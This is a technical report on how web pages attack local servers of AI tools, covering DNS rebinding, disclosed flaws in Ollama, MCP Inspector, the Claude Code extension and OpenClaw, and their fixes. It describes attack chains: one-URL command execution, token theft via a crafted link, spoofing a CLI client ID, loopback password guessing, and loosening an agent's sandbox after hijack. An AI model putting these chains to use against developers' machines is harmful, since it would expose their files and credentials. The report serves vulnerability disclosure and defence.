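The book Securing Java dates the Princeton discovery to February 1996 and calls the attack "Jumping the Firewall". Netscape fixed it in Navigator 2.01, though Dean and colleagues warned that another flaw they had found reopened the hole. According to Jackson and colleagues, Java later let an applet connect only to the IP address it came from. They trace the version of the attack that uses a changing DNS answer, shown above on the example panel, to 2001.

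### DNS pinning

Browsers could have followed Java and made the server's IP address part of a page's origin. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a browser behind a proxy doesn't know the server's real address. A web application that stays open for hours, such as Gmail, would also probably stop working if its domain name switched to another machine's address.

Browser makers chose a looser measure called DNS pinning. The browser keeps the first address it receives for a name for a set period, regardless of the record's time-to-live. During that period, the attacker can't make the browser resolve the name to 127.0.0.1.

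Host names also change addresses for legitimate reasons. A website may switch to a backup server after a failure. When an employee joins the company's private network, a host name that used to lead to a public address may now lead to an internal one, which looks exactly like rebinding. Browsers therefore dropped their pins under some conditions, which an attacker could create. Internet Explorer 7 held a pin for 30 minutes, but if the DNS server had supplied two addresses and the first stopped responding, the browser switched to the second within a second. Opera 9 held a pin for about 12 minutes but could drop it after 4 seconds. Safari 3 held its pins for only one second.

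Plug-ins weakened pinning further. Java kept its pins separate from the browser's, and the version of Flash that Jackson and colleagues tested kept none. The browser could therefore keep using the attacker's address while a plug-in on the same page connected to the target.

To find out how many people this exposed, the researchers bought an advertisement in 2007 that tried a harmless version of the attack through Flash. It succeeded in 60.1 percent of 50,951 displays. They estimated that an attacker could spend less than $100 to hijack 100,000 internet addresses for long enough to send spam or fake clicks on advertisements. According to the timeline in Stanford Security Lab's *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007), the lab warned vendors in April, Sun released a fix for Java in October and Adobe released one for Flash in December.

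The success rate has little bearing on current browsers, which don't run Flash, but the time people left the page open is still relevant. In the successful attacks, the page stayed open for a median of 32 seconds, and for more than 256 seconds in a quarter of them. Many such visitors would stay long enough for an attacker who needs only a few seconds to rebind a name.

By 2019, DNS rebinding could be done in a few seconds without any plug-in. At the DEF CON security conference, Doussot and Meyer of the security company NCC Group presented *State of DNS Rebinding* and a tool that cut the time from 60 seconds to 3. APNIC's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023), adapted from NCC Group's research blog, reported that rebinding to local services in Chrome still took about three seconds on Linux and macOS, despite new restrictions in the browser.

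Caches outside the browser can slow the attack down. Intruder's *Tricks for Reliable Split-Second DNS Rebinding in Chrome and Safari* found that a new Ubuntu server kept a DNS answer for five minutes, and that the minimum on one private network was 30 minutes. Chrome and Safari also tried private addresses before public ones, which happened to defeat an older method that supplied both at once. But the same research found ways to rebind in a fraction of a second in Chrome, Edge and Safari if the victim's machine had IPv6. Caching delays may protect some visitors, but panel developers can't rely on them.

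### Filtering DNS answers

A network can also block rebinding during the DNS lookup. Jackson and colleagues wrote dnswall, a 300-line program that changes DNS answers if they give an outside name an internal address. The router systems OpenWrt and DD-WRT added similar protection, as did Dnsmasq, a DNS server common on home routers. If the filter catches the answer containing 127.0.0.1, the attacker's domain name never resolves to the panel's address.

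The filter has to recognise every form of DNS answer that leads to a local or internal machine. Many machines respond on all addresses that begin with 127, and IPv6 has its own loopback address and two ways of embedding IPv4 addresses. A DNS answer can also give another host name inside the company instead of an address. Doussot and Meyer presented three ways around common protections. According to NCC Group's page for their tool, *Singularity of Origin*, attackers can also bypass the protections that DNS providers advertise, and encrypting DNS lookups with DNS over HTTPS has no effect on the attack.

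A filter built to protect an office network may also fail to block loopback addresses. Jackson and colleagues suggested that firewall software on the computer itself could block outside names from resolving to them. A laptop usually uses the DNS server assigned by whatever network it joins, so the panel cannot control whether that server filters anything, but it can check the Host header on every network.

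### Ollama, 2024

Ollama is an open-source program that runs language models on the user's own computer. Other programs control it by sending requests to a set of web addresses, its API, which required no login in early 2024. Doussot (2024) reported in *Technical Advisory* that a web page could use DNS rebinding to gain full access to the API in as little as three seconds, even if the user had not made it public. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2024-28224.

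With that access, an attacker could chat with the user's models, delete them or overload the machine. Doussot also used two of Ollama's normal functions to steal a file. The first request created a new model and listed a file on the disk as one of its parts. Ollama added the file without checking that it contained model data. The second request uploaded the new model to a registry (a server for sharing models) that the caller could choose.

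For the test, Doussot wrote a small server that imitated a registry. The server reported that it already had the large language model, so Ollama skipped uploading those several gigabytes and sent only the smaller parts, including the stolen file. An attacker could take any file the Ollama process had permission to read.

Users have good reasons to build models from local files and share them, so Ollama could not simply remove these functions. They became dangerous because a web page could call them. The problem is worse for an agent's control panel, because its normal functions include running commands.

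OSV's *Ollama DNS rebinding vulnerability* (2024), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Its description mentions unauthorised chats, deleted models and exhausted resources but omits file theft, probably the worst consequence for most users.

NCC Group reported the flaw to Ollama's developers on 8 March 2024, and the developers added a fix to the public source code the same day. NCC Group confirmed the next day that the fix worked. Ollama released it in version 0.1.29 on 14 March, and NCC Group published its advisory on 8 April. The developers had asked whether NCC Group could publish later to give more people time to update, but NCC Group preferred to keep the date because anyone could already see the fix in the source code.

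The advisory recommends checking the Host header against exact values. A server listening at 127.0.0.1 on port 3000 should accept only `127.0.0.1:3000` and `localhost:3000`, plus other loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.2 if the installation uses them. Doussot advises against relying on DNS filters as the main defence.

He also recommends TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, for all services "if possible", including those on localhost. The certificate check would stop rebinding, but TLS is harder to set up on a developer's machine because the browser has to trust a certificate for a local address. A Host allowlist needs no setup by the user.

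Doussot asks for authentication on services that listen on any network interface. If a server accepts connections from the local network, another computer can contact it without a browser and put any value in the Host header. Two years later, fdzdev (2026) pointed out in *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* that NVIDIA's NemoClaw still started Ollama in a way that opened its API to the whole local network.

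## MCP Inspector and the Claude Code extension, 2025: tokens come to agent tools

A Host allowlist blocks DNS rebinding, but neither it nor a loopback address can identify the client making a request. In 2025, researchers reported flaws in two tools from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The tools' local servers acted on requests from any client. Anthropic fixed both by requiring a token, a long random secret that a client must present with each request or connection.

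### A control panel that started any program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how agents call tools offered by separate server programs. MCP Inspector is Anthropic's control panel for testing those servers. A developer connects it to a server, looks through the tools and calls them by hand. Tenable, a security company, reported that Inspector was downloaded more than 38,000 times a week. Some developers ran it without installing it separately, by typing the `mcp dev` command given in the quickstart guide for MCP's official Python toolkit (Lumelsky, 2025, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*).

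Inspector consisted of a web server on port 6274, which delivered the page, and a proxy on port 6277, which connected to the MCP server under test. Developers most often run an MCP server without a network port, so the proxy started it as an ordinary program and exchanged text with it through standard input and output. The page sent the proxy the program to start and its arguments in the URL of a GET request.

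The proxy started whatever program the request named. It required no password or token and did not check that the program was an MCP server. Tenable tested this with a system command that only waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it.

An attacker could therefore fit the whole attack into one URL. AtomicByte (2025), in *MCP*, showed that a hostile page could open the calculator on a visitor's computer without a script, by loading the URL in a frame. Tenable used a script to obtain a remote command line with the privileges of the account that ran the proxy. Because the proxy's normal job was to start programs, the attacker didn't need to get an agent to follow instructions.

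Inspector's page and proxy used different ports and therefore had different origins, so the proxy had to send CORS headers for the page to work. It sent the wildcard `*`, which let every other site read its responses too. Tenable describes the browser sending a preflight, which the proxy approved, before the request that started the program. But a plain GET needs no preflight, and a frame doesn't use CORS at all. With stricter CORS headers, a hostile page could still have started the program but could not have read the proxy's reply.

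The proxy also accepted connections on every network interface, so another computer on the same network could send it the request without a browser. It did not check the Host header, so DNS rebinding worked as well.

### How 0.0.0.0 reached the local machine

A server that binds to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. The address has no proper meaning as a destination, but on Linux and macOS a connection to it reaches the machine itself, including servers that listen only on 127.0.0.1.

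Chrome had begun to restrict requests from public websites to private addresses. According to AtomicByte, the restriction did not cover 0.0.0.0 on Linux, so a page could use that address to reach a local server even where Chrome blocked 127.0.0.1. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, had publicized the gap in 2024 and used it in its demonstration against Inspector. He called the gap 19 years old and wrote in June 2025 that Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, had still not closed it.

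MCP Inspector was vulnerable even without the 0.0.0.0 address, since the examples from Tenable and AtomicByte sent the request to 127.0.0.1. Blocking 0.0.0.0 in the browser would have closed one route to the proxy, but the proxy would still have run any program for a caller who reached it another way.

### From the first report to version 0.14.1

Tenable asked Anthropic for a security contact on 6 March 2025. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, the two companies then spent almost three weeks discussing whether Tenable had to report through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform whose policies conflicted with Tenable's. Tenable sent the details on 26 March. Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April and learned that another researcher had already reported it.

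AtomicByte published the attack in early May, explaining that it had waited a few weeks, that Anthropic had marked some of its reports as duplicates, and that it had no date for a fix. For more than a month afterward, anyone could copy the attack, and developers had no fixed version to install.

Anthropic confirmed on 13 June that it had released the fix, version 0.14.1, 79 days after receiving the details. Ollama's developers had taken less than a day to fix their flaw in 2024, but they added a Host check, which is a smaller change than a token because it doesn't affect how people open the panel. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the entry for the Inspector flaw, rates it 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the common severity scale for software flaws, and gives missing authentication as the cause.

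### The Claude Code extension

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which developers can run in a terminal. An extension links it to the developer's code editor so the agent can see open files and selected text. The extension runs a small MCP server inside the editor, and the terminal program connects to it over a WebSocket.

Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes a server that listened only on localhost and required no credential. Any page in the developer's browser could open a WebSocket to it and call its tools. Schneider had named this attack twelve years earlier, though this version needed no cookie. An Origin check would have been unusually simple, because the server had no web page of its own and could have refused every handshake from a web page.

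The damage depended on the editor, according to *CVE-2025-52882 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. In VS Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor, an attacker could read arbitrary files, see which files were open and track what the developer selected. In JetBrains editors such as PyCharm, the attacker could get selections, syntax errors and the list of open files.

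Running code was harder because, according to NVD, it required the developer to have a Jupyter notebook open and accept a malicious prompt. (A Jupyter notebook is a document containing code that the user can run one piece at a time.) Datadog Security Labs mentions code execution in notebooks but leaves out these conditions, which makes the flaw sound more like Inspector's than it was. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation, supports NVD's narrower account, since it describes a confirmation prompt in the editor each time Claude tries to run code in a notebook.

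File access alone could still be harmful. Datadog's researchers demonstrated it on a file of their own and noted that an attacker could take cloud credentials the same way. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8.

NVD dates the patch to 13 June 2025, the same day as Inspector's fix. Anthropic published its advisory ten days later and removed the vulnerable versions from the extension stores. The patched versions were 1.0.24 for VS Code and 0.1.9 for JetBrains. VS Code installed the update automatically, but developers had to restart the extension or the editor to apply it.

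### Why a changing port did not help

Inspector used port 6277 by default. The Claude Code extension assigned its port dynamically, so an attacker couldn't know it in advance.

The page could still find the server's port by running a script that tried to open a WebSocket on each of the 65,535 possible ports until a connection succeeded. Nothing limited the number of wrong guesses, and Datadog notes that browsers showed no warning about WebSocket connections to localhost. In Datadog's demonstration, the script found the server on port 42603.

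A token can withstand this kind of search because it is much longer. Inspector's token has 64 hexadecimal digits, which gives about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Anthropic kept the random port in the Claude Code extension and added a token, according to *Claude Code Digest*.

### How the client gets the token

Unlike an anti-forgery token, a token that serves as a login has to reach the client by some route other than the panel's page. Jupyter had already solved this problem for notebooks. Its local server, which runs code on request as an agent's panel does, prints a link containing a random token in the terminal when it starts. Lumelsky compares Inspector's fix to Jupyter's approach and notes that both tools now require a token by default.

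MCP Inspector's *Merge commit from fork*, the change that became version 0.14.1, works like this:

1. When the proxy starts, it generates a random token and prints it in the terminal, together with a link to Inspector's page that includes the token.
2. The developer opens the link, and the page's script takes the token from the address and stores it in the browser.
3. The script sends the token to the proxy in the `Authorization` header of each request.
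4. The proxy rejects requests that don't have the right token.

Inspector used to open the browser automatically. The new version stopped doing so when authentication was on, so that the developer would use the link. According to the commit's user instructions, the token goes into the browser's local storage, which would keep it indefinitely, but the code puts it in session storage, which lasts only as long as the tab.

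If the example panel adopted this method, an instruction from its own page would look like this, with the token shortened:

```
POST /run HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8700
Origin: http://127.0.0.1:8700
Authorization: Bearer 7c41e0...
Content-Type: application/json
```

A script at `attacker.example` can't produce the `Authorization` line because it can't read the developer's terminal, and the same-origin policy stops it from reading the panel page's storage. The browser also doesn't add this token to the script's requests, as it might add a cookie.

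The Claude Code extension has a different kind of client, so Anthropic delivered its token through a lock file on the developer's disk. The extension writes the token to the file, and Claude Code reads it from there and presents it when opening the WebSocket. The developer doesn't have to copy anything, and a web page can't read the file.

### Where a token can leak

A stolen token works as well for the thief as for the developer. Each way of carrying it exposes it to someone different:

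| Where the token travels | What keeps it from a foreign page | Where it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| URL | The page never sees the link | Browser history, server logs and the Referer header |
| Request header | Only the panel's own script adds it | Any script that gets into the panel's page |
| Cookie | The page can't read it | Other local servers under the same host name |
| Local file | Web pages can't read the disk | Other programs in the developer's account, and backups |

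Inspector's link puts the token in a URL once, when the developer opens the page. MCPJam, a separate tool that also has an inspector for MCP servers, put its token in the address of every event stream, a long-running response through which the server sends updates. Its developers did this because EventSource, the function browsers provide for these streams, can't send custom headers.

In April 2026 a contributor, sebastiondev, proposed in *security* using a cookie instead. The contributor rated the problem as modest because MCPJam's server listened on localhost by default and checked Origin. But those measures would not help once someone found the token in a log or synchronised browser history, and the token had no visible expiry date.

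The proposed cookie is `SameSite=Strict`, which stops a page on an ordinary website from using it, and is limited to addresses under `/api/`. Browsers ignore the port when they send cookies, so the cookie does not isolate MCPJam from other local servers. Only the Origin check would stop a page on another localhost port from using the cookie, and a program on that port could receive the cookie if it also used addresses under `/api/`.

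A header avoids both problems, but the page's script has to hold the token to send it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes a later flaw in Inspector that the token did not prevent. If a developer connected Inspector to an untrusted MCP server, that server could return a crafted redirect address and inject a script into Inspector's page. Because the proxy trusted that page, the script could then run commands through the proxy. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by checking the addresses more strictly.

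A token in a file never has to pass through the browser. Its safety depends on file permissions, which should restrict it to the developer's account, and on attackers having no other way to read the disk. A flaw like the one in Deluge, which let an outsider read local files, would also expose the token.

### What the Origin and Host checks add

Version 0.14.1 also made the proxy listen only on 127.0.0.1 by default and accept only the origin of Inspector's own page. Lumelsky writes that the Origin check "mitigates the browser attack vectors completely", which overstates its effect. The token stops AtomicByte's frame, but an Origin check that allowed requests without an Origin header would not, because the frame sends a GET without one. The Origin check still helps if a hostile page learns the token, because the page can't change the origin that the browser reports.

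Lumelsky also says that the repaired proxy verifies the Host header, but the commit's instructions, under the heading "DNS Rebinding Protection", mention only Origin. A GET request from a rebound page has no Origin header, so the token again provided the protection. Inspector's page did not contain the token, so an attacker could not have obtained it by fetching the page through rebinding.

Developers who reloaded Inspector without the full link, or opened it from a bookmark, could find every request failing because the browser no longer had the token. In May 2026, *feat(auth): inject MCP_INSPECTOR_API_TOKEN into served index.html* (cliffhall, 2026) fixed this by writing the token into the page each time the server delivers it. Bookmarks now work, but any program that can fetch the page can read the token from it. The server also tells browsers not to cache the page, so that they don't reuse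 an old token after a restart.

Inspector's page contains the token, so only the Host check stops a page that uses DNS rebinding from reading it, according to Inspector's current documentation on the Model Context Protocol website. Inspector therefore checks the Host header before it answers any request, including one for the main page.

Inspector's allowlist is looser than the exact one recommended for the example panel. It ignores the port and accepts localhost, any numeric IP address, and any names the developer has added. Accepting numeric addresses does not allow rebinding, because the browser doesn't look them up in DNS. A request sent directly to 0.0.0.0 would pass the Host check, but it would still need the token.

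Inspector lets automated tests open its page with a link that connects to an MCP server and calls one of the server's tools. If Inspector acted on any such link, a hostile site could send the developer's browser to one, and Inspector's own page would make the request with the right Origin and token. According to the documentation, Inspector therefore acts on a link only if the link itself contains the token.

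These defaults are hard to remove by accident. According to the Model Context Protocol site's instructions, a developer can add allowed origins but can't turn the Origin check off, and Inspector listens on all interfaces only if the developer sets `DANGEROUSLY_BIND_ALL_INTERFACES`. Inspector's ready-made container sets it because a container has to accept connections from outside itself. The instructions warn developers to publish the container's port only on 127.0.0.1. Otherwise, another computer on the network could fetch the page, read the token and start programs.

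### Attacks seen on the internet and through browsers

The public evidence of attacks on Inspector concerns copies that people had exposed to the internet. CrowdSec's *MCP Inspector* (2025), based on reports from a network of servers, describes automated scanning of the whole internet. It says the flaw is commonly targeted but lists only one attacking address.

Other records conflict on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. EIP's *CVE-2025-49596* shows that the security company VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 15 October 2025, while an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". Only one of the five public exploits EIP lists is a working attack on MCP Inspector. Two are for MCPJam's inspector, one is a training exercise about leaked login tokens, and one only scans for vulnerable copies.

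MCP Inspector is easy to confuse with MCPJam's inspector, which had a similar flaw in versions up to 1.4.2. An attacker could exploit MCPJam's flaw without a user clicking anything. The same was true of MCP Inspector if the attacker could reach its proxy over the network, because the proxy accepted connections from other computers by default. OSV nevertheless calls MCPJam's flaw more severe, on the grounds that MCP Inspector's required a user to click a malicious link.

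Decoy servers show that interest in MCP grew. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had set up several by November 2025 and recorded no attack specific to MCP. OffSeq reports that roughly 1,000 sources reached a decoy that ran without authentication between May and July 2026. Of these, 24 exploited it, running 628 shell commands in total. All of this traffic came directly over the network.

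None of these reports describes an attack on Inspector through a developer's browser, and neither Datadog nor NVD mentions exploitation of the Claude Code extension. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks took place, because a browser's request to a loopback address never leaves the computer, so internet honeypots and network sensors can't record it. Evidence of an attack would have to come from the developer's machine or the hostile page.

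## OpenClaw, early 2026: a stolen token and a guessed password

Anthropic repaired MCP Inspector and the Claude Code extension by adding a token. OpenClaw already asked for a token or password when it became popular in January 2026, but within about a month researchers had published two ways to bypass that login. One used a link that made OpenClaw's control panel send its token to an attacker, and the other used a web page that guessed the password.

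Many reports confuse the token theft with the password flaw. The token theft is CVE-2026-25253, which affected versions before 2026.1.29 (NVD, *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026). The password flaw is CVE-2026-32025, which affected versions before 2026.2.25 (NVD, *CVE-2026-32025*). Its nickname, "ClawJacked", appears in TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'*. RootShell (2026) describes the password flaw under the token theft's CVE number. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but OpenClaw's own advisory gives it as 2026.2.25.

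### The gateway and its clients

OpenClaw calls the server behind its control panel the gateway. It listens on port 18789 and serves the panel's page, which then communicates with the gateway over a WebSocket on the same port. OpenClaw's command-line tool and its desktop and phone apps connect to the same WebSocket.

A client logs in with a token or with a password that the user chose. It also sends a client ID, which identifies the kind of program. Luz lists the accepted IDs, including `openclaw-control-ui` for the panel's page, `webchat` for a chat window embedded in another page and `cli` for the command-line tool. The gateway then grants the client scopes, which are permissions for groups of commands. The `operator.admin` scope covers almost everything.

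A new device normally also needs the user's approval, a step called pairing. The device creates a pair of cryptographic keys and signs a random challenge from the gateway. According to *Control UI*, OpenClaw's manual page for the panel, the user has to approve each device only once. Pairing protects a user whose token has leaked, because a stranger's device would still need approval. But the gateway automatically approved devices that connected from a loopback address.

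### How a link gave away the token

The panel's page has to know which gateway to connect to. It accepted an address for this in its own URL, presumably so that users could open a gateway running on another machine. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces what the page did with that address:

1. It saved the address in the browser's storage, replacing the old one.
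2. It connected to the new address immediately.
3. It sent the stored token to the new address as part of the login.

Together, the three steps let whoever wrote the link decide who received the token. Each step looks harmless alone, because saving the address spares the user from entering it again, connecting at once saves a click, and a client has to send its token to log in. The steps were in different source files, so a reviewer reading only one file would have had little reason to worry.

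To use the flaw, a hostile page opened the panel's address in another window and named the attacker's server as the gateway. The browser loaded the real panel from the real gateway, so the panel's script had the right origin to read the stored token. The script then sent the token to the attacker's server. The same-origin policy didn't prevent this because it doesn't control where the panel's own script sends what it reads.

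Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, compares this to cross-site request forgery because loading a URL was enough to change a setting. In an ordinary forgery, though, the server under attack receives the forged command and can refuse it. Here the gateway received only a normal request for its page, with the right Host header, and the token went to the attacker's server over a separate connection. Neither an Origin check nor a Host allowlist on the gateway could therefore have stopped the theft.

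### How the token got back to the gateway

If the victim's gateway was open to the internet, the attacker could now log in directly. But most users ran OpenClaw on their own computers, according to depthfirst, and the attacker's server could not reach port 18789 on those machines.

The hostile page, running in the victim's browser, fetched the stolen token from the attacker's server, opened a WebSocket to the gateway on the loopback address and logged in. This second half of the attack was the hijacking that Schneider described in 2013, with a stolen token in place of a cookie. It worked because the gateway did not check the Origin header at all in January, as both depthfirst and Branquinho found. Once logged in, the attacker could also relax the agent's approval and sandbox settings, so those settings did not limit what the attacker could do.

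An Origin check would have blocked the attacker's web page from connecting to the gateway through the victim's browser with the stolen token, but not the attacker's own program from logging in directly to a gateway that was reachable over the network. A longer token would not have helped in either case.

### What the confirmation prompt changed

Version 2026.1.29 made the page ask the user before connecting to a new gateway address. A link could still propose an address, but the page would send the token there only if the user agreed. GCVE's copy of OpenClaw's advisory, *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), describes no other change.

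The prompt works only if the user notices that the address is wrong. Someone who clicks a link and sees a prompt about a gateway in their own panel may well accept it. MCP Inspector later avoided this problem by ignoring connection links that did not already contain its token.

The panel now also limits where a token can go. According to OpenClaw's manual, the page keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address, and it does not store passwords. If the page keeps tokens separately for each address, it should not send the local gateway's token to a different gateway specified in a link. This addresses the third step without relying on the user's judgement.

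Other parts of OpenClaw had the same weakness. Its *Changelog* records that version 2026.2.3 began to require explicit credentials when someone overrides the gateway address. In a related change, the developers first withheld saved credentials from every overridden address, then only from public ones, because the broader rule could disrupt people who switch between local and private networks. OpenClaw's note on that change lists addresses beginning with 192.168 among the exceptions, so a command given such an address can still send the saved credential to whichever machine answers there. NVD's *CVE-2026-26322* describes another route, closed in version 2026.2.14, in which a tool call could supply the gateway address.

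### Two discoveries in one week

Branquinho works for Ethiack, a company that sells automated security testing. On 26 January, Ethiack gave its AI agent the address of a test installation and no source code. The agent found the token theft flaw in about an hour and 40 minutes. Ethiack reported it to OpenClaw the same evening and proposed a fix the next day. The developers had added a fix to the main source code by the evening of 28 January.

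depthfirst, which sells a tool that analyses source code, found the theft with that tool and published its account on 1 February. Its researcher combined the tool's finding with the missing Origin check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

depthfirst told readers that versions up to 2026.1.24-1 were vulnerable, but the official advisory extends the range to 2026.1.28. A user who relied on depthfirst's post alone could have kept a vulnerable version.

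### An Origin check with exceptions

By late February the gateway had an Origin check. The changelog does not mention one in any release from 2026.1.31 to 2026.2.6, so it is unclear when the developers added it. According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation, the panel accepted WebSocket connections only from its own origin, unless the user listed others.

Luz found that the gateway applied the check only to clients that identified themselves as the panel's page or as web chat. OpenClaw's developers had exempted the command-line tool and the native apps because those programs are not web pages and so have no origin to check. But each client supplies its own ID, so a script on a hostile page could identify itself as `cli`, and the gateway would then ignore the Origin header that the browser had added.

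This is what the gateway could observe in each case:

| | OpenClaw's command-line tool | Script on a hostile page |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1 |
| Client ID | `cli` | `cli` |
| Device key | Created by the tool | Created by the script |
| Origin header | None | `https://attacker.example` |

Only the last row tells them apart, and it is the one value that the script can't choose.

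The gateway next checked whether the client was local. Because the source address was 127.0.0.1, it paired the script's newly created device without notifying the user, so the attacker now needed only the password.

### Guessing the password

After ten failed logins within a minute, the gateway blocked further attempts for five minutes. But it exempted loopback addresses by default, so it didn't count or slow the script's guesses.

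Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second from a browser script, even though each guess needed a new WebSocket connection, a challenge and a signature. The table shows how long it takes to try a whole list of passwords at 300 guesses a second. The last column assumes that the limit applied and that the attacker made ten guesses a minute without triggering the five-minute lockout, which slightly favors the attacker.

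| Passwords on the list | 300 guesses a second | 10 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 5 minutes 33 seconds | 7 days |

Such lists normally start with the most common passwords, so a weak one would be guessed sooner. The attacker also needs the page to stay open. In the successful attacks in the 2007 advertising experiment on DNS rebinding, half of the pages stayed open long enough for about 9,600 guesses, and a quarter long enough for about 77,000. With the limit in place, the attacker could have made only a handful of guesses before most visitors left.

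Guessing a random token would take too long at either speed. A 128-bit token has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. At 300 guesses a second, trying them all would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. A million browsers guessing together would still need about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

### Who was exposed

OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), which reproduces OpenClaw's advisory, calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the user had chosen password login, set a guessable password and opened a hostile page. OpenClaw's setup program creates a token by default, so people who kept that default were safe from guessing.

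Luz says the flaw affects the bare gateway "running exactly as documented". That is accurate, since the documentation offers passwords, but Luz doesn't mention that setup creates a token unless the user chooses otherwise. Luz also reports that OpenClaw's security team classed the flaw as high severity, while the published advisory labels it moderate. OSV lists CVSS scores of 7.5 under version 3 and 5.7 under version 4.

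The two flaws therefore put different users at risk. The January attack could steal a token of any strength, as long as the panel's page had stored it. The February attack needed a weak password, but it worked even if the user had never opened the panel in that browser.

### The network address as proof of identity

In February's attack, the gateway used the source address both to approve the new device and to exempt it from the limit on login attempts. Each time, it treated a connection from the user's computer as coming from the user, although any site open in the user's browser could have caused it.

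Both exemptions had practical reasons. A user who has just installed OpenClaw would find it odd to approve their own terminal. A login limit on loopback could also shut the user out, because all local programs share the same address and one misconfigured script could use up the attempts for all of them. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that loopback connections are never locked out so that the command-line tool can always have its credentials checked.

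OpenClaw's browser relay relied on the same assumption. The relay is a local server on port 18792 that lets the agent control tabs in the user's Chrome browser through an extension. It checked that connections came from loopback but did not require a secret or block connections from web pages. According to Miggo's *GHSA-mr32-vwc2-5j6h*, a website could potentially connect to the relay, take cookies from other open tabs and run scripts in them. NVD's *CVE-2026-28458* says the attack required the user to have installed and enabled the extension. OpenClaw fixed the relay in version 2026.2.1.

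A separate set of local routes for controlling the browser was open to cross-site request forgery. A hostile page could make OpenClaw open tabs, start or stop the browser and change its cookies. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has refused requests that would change something if their Origin or Referer is not a loopback address, or if Sec-Fetch-Site is `cross-site`, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*.

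Trusting the address can fail even without a browser. OpenClaw can receive iMessages through BlueBubbles, which delivers each message by sending a request to the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) reports that the gateway accepted any such request from a loopback address without checking the password. Some users put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from the internet and passes them on. The proxy usually runs on the same machine and connects over loopback, so requests from strangers also arrived from 127.0.0.1.

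Binding to loopback limits who can attempt a login, but it should not replace any part of the login itself.

### The February fix

OpenClaw released 2026.2.25 less than 24 hours after Oasis reported the flaw, according to Luz. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain*, the code change behind the fix, altered all three behaviours:

- The gateway checks the Origin header whenever a direct connection has one, regardless of the client ID.
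- It counts failed logins from browsers separately, with no exemption for loopback.
- It no longer pairs a browser client silently unless the client identifies itself as the panel's page or as web chat.

The first change alone stops the attack Luz described. The gateway rejects connections from `https://attacker.example` before it checks the password. The command-line tool sends no Origin header, so it works as before.

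The other two changes matter if a page passes the Origin check, which could happen if an attacker gets a script into a page whose origin the user has allowed. The script could still identify itself as the panel's page and be paired silently, but it could no longer guess passwords at full speed.

At first, the gateway counted failed logins from all browser pages on the machine together. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, it now keeps a separate count for each origin, so that repeated failures from one local page don't lock out another. This suggests that pages from more than one local port can reach the login.

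### What later releases changed

The February fix skipped the new Origin check for requests whose headers showed that they had come through a proxy, because the developers wanted to keep supporting such installations. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes how a hostile page could exploit this exception in a login mode where the gateway lets a trusted proxy authenticate users and accepts the identity it passes on. The page could open a WebSocket through the proxy, inherit the visitor's identity and obtain `operator.admin`. In a test, the page read the gateway's configuration. Version 2026.3.11 removed the exception in March.

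The Origin check thus took several releases to cover every browser:

| Version | Browser connections whose Origin the gateway checked |
|---|---|
| Before 2026.1.29 | None, in the versions that depthfirst and Branquinho tested |
| 2026.2.24 | Those that identified themselves as the panel's page or web chat |
| 2026.2.25 | All, except some that came through a proxy |
| 2026.3.11 | All |

OpenClaw has also become stricter about which origins it accepts. In its July 2026 documentation, it tells users with a public panel to list the allowed origins in full. Without a list, the gateway accepts a page from its own origin only if the host is private, such as a loopback address or a name ending in `.local`. It would reject a page that used DNS rebinding under the name `attacker.example`. An optional setting makes the gateway fall back on the Host header, which rebinding could exploit. OpenClaw calls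 this setting "a dangerous security downgrade".

Besides the client ID, the gateway had accepted other unverified claims from clients. Before version 2026.2.2, a client could skip the device check by including a token that the gateway had not yet validated, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026). OpenClaw's release notes say that version 2026.2.25 stopped unpaired devices that logged in with the shared token from giving themselves operator scopes. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a similar flaw, found later in the login mode that relies on a proxy, where the gateway accepted the scopes a client declared before anyone had approved them.

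By contrast, OpenClaw still trusts loopback connections from programs other than browsers. According to the current configuration guide, it pairs local devices silently by default, though a user can set `autoApproveLocal` to false and approve every device by hand. Loopback connections are also still exempt from the login limit by default. The gateway now delays its replies to repeated wrong guesses from loopback, but OpenClaw acknowledges on its network exposure page that this doesn't stop an attacker who opens many connections at once, because the gateway compares each password before it delays the reply.

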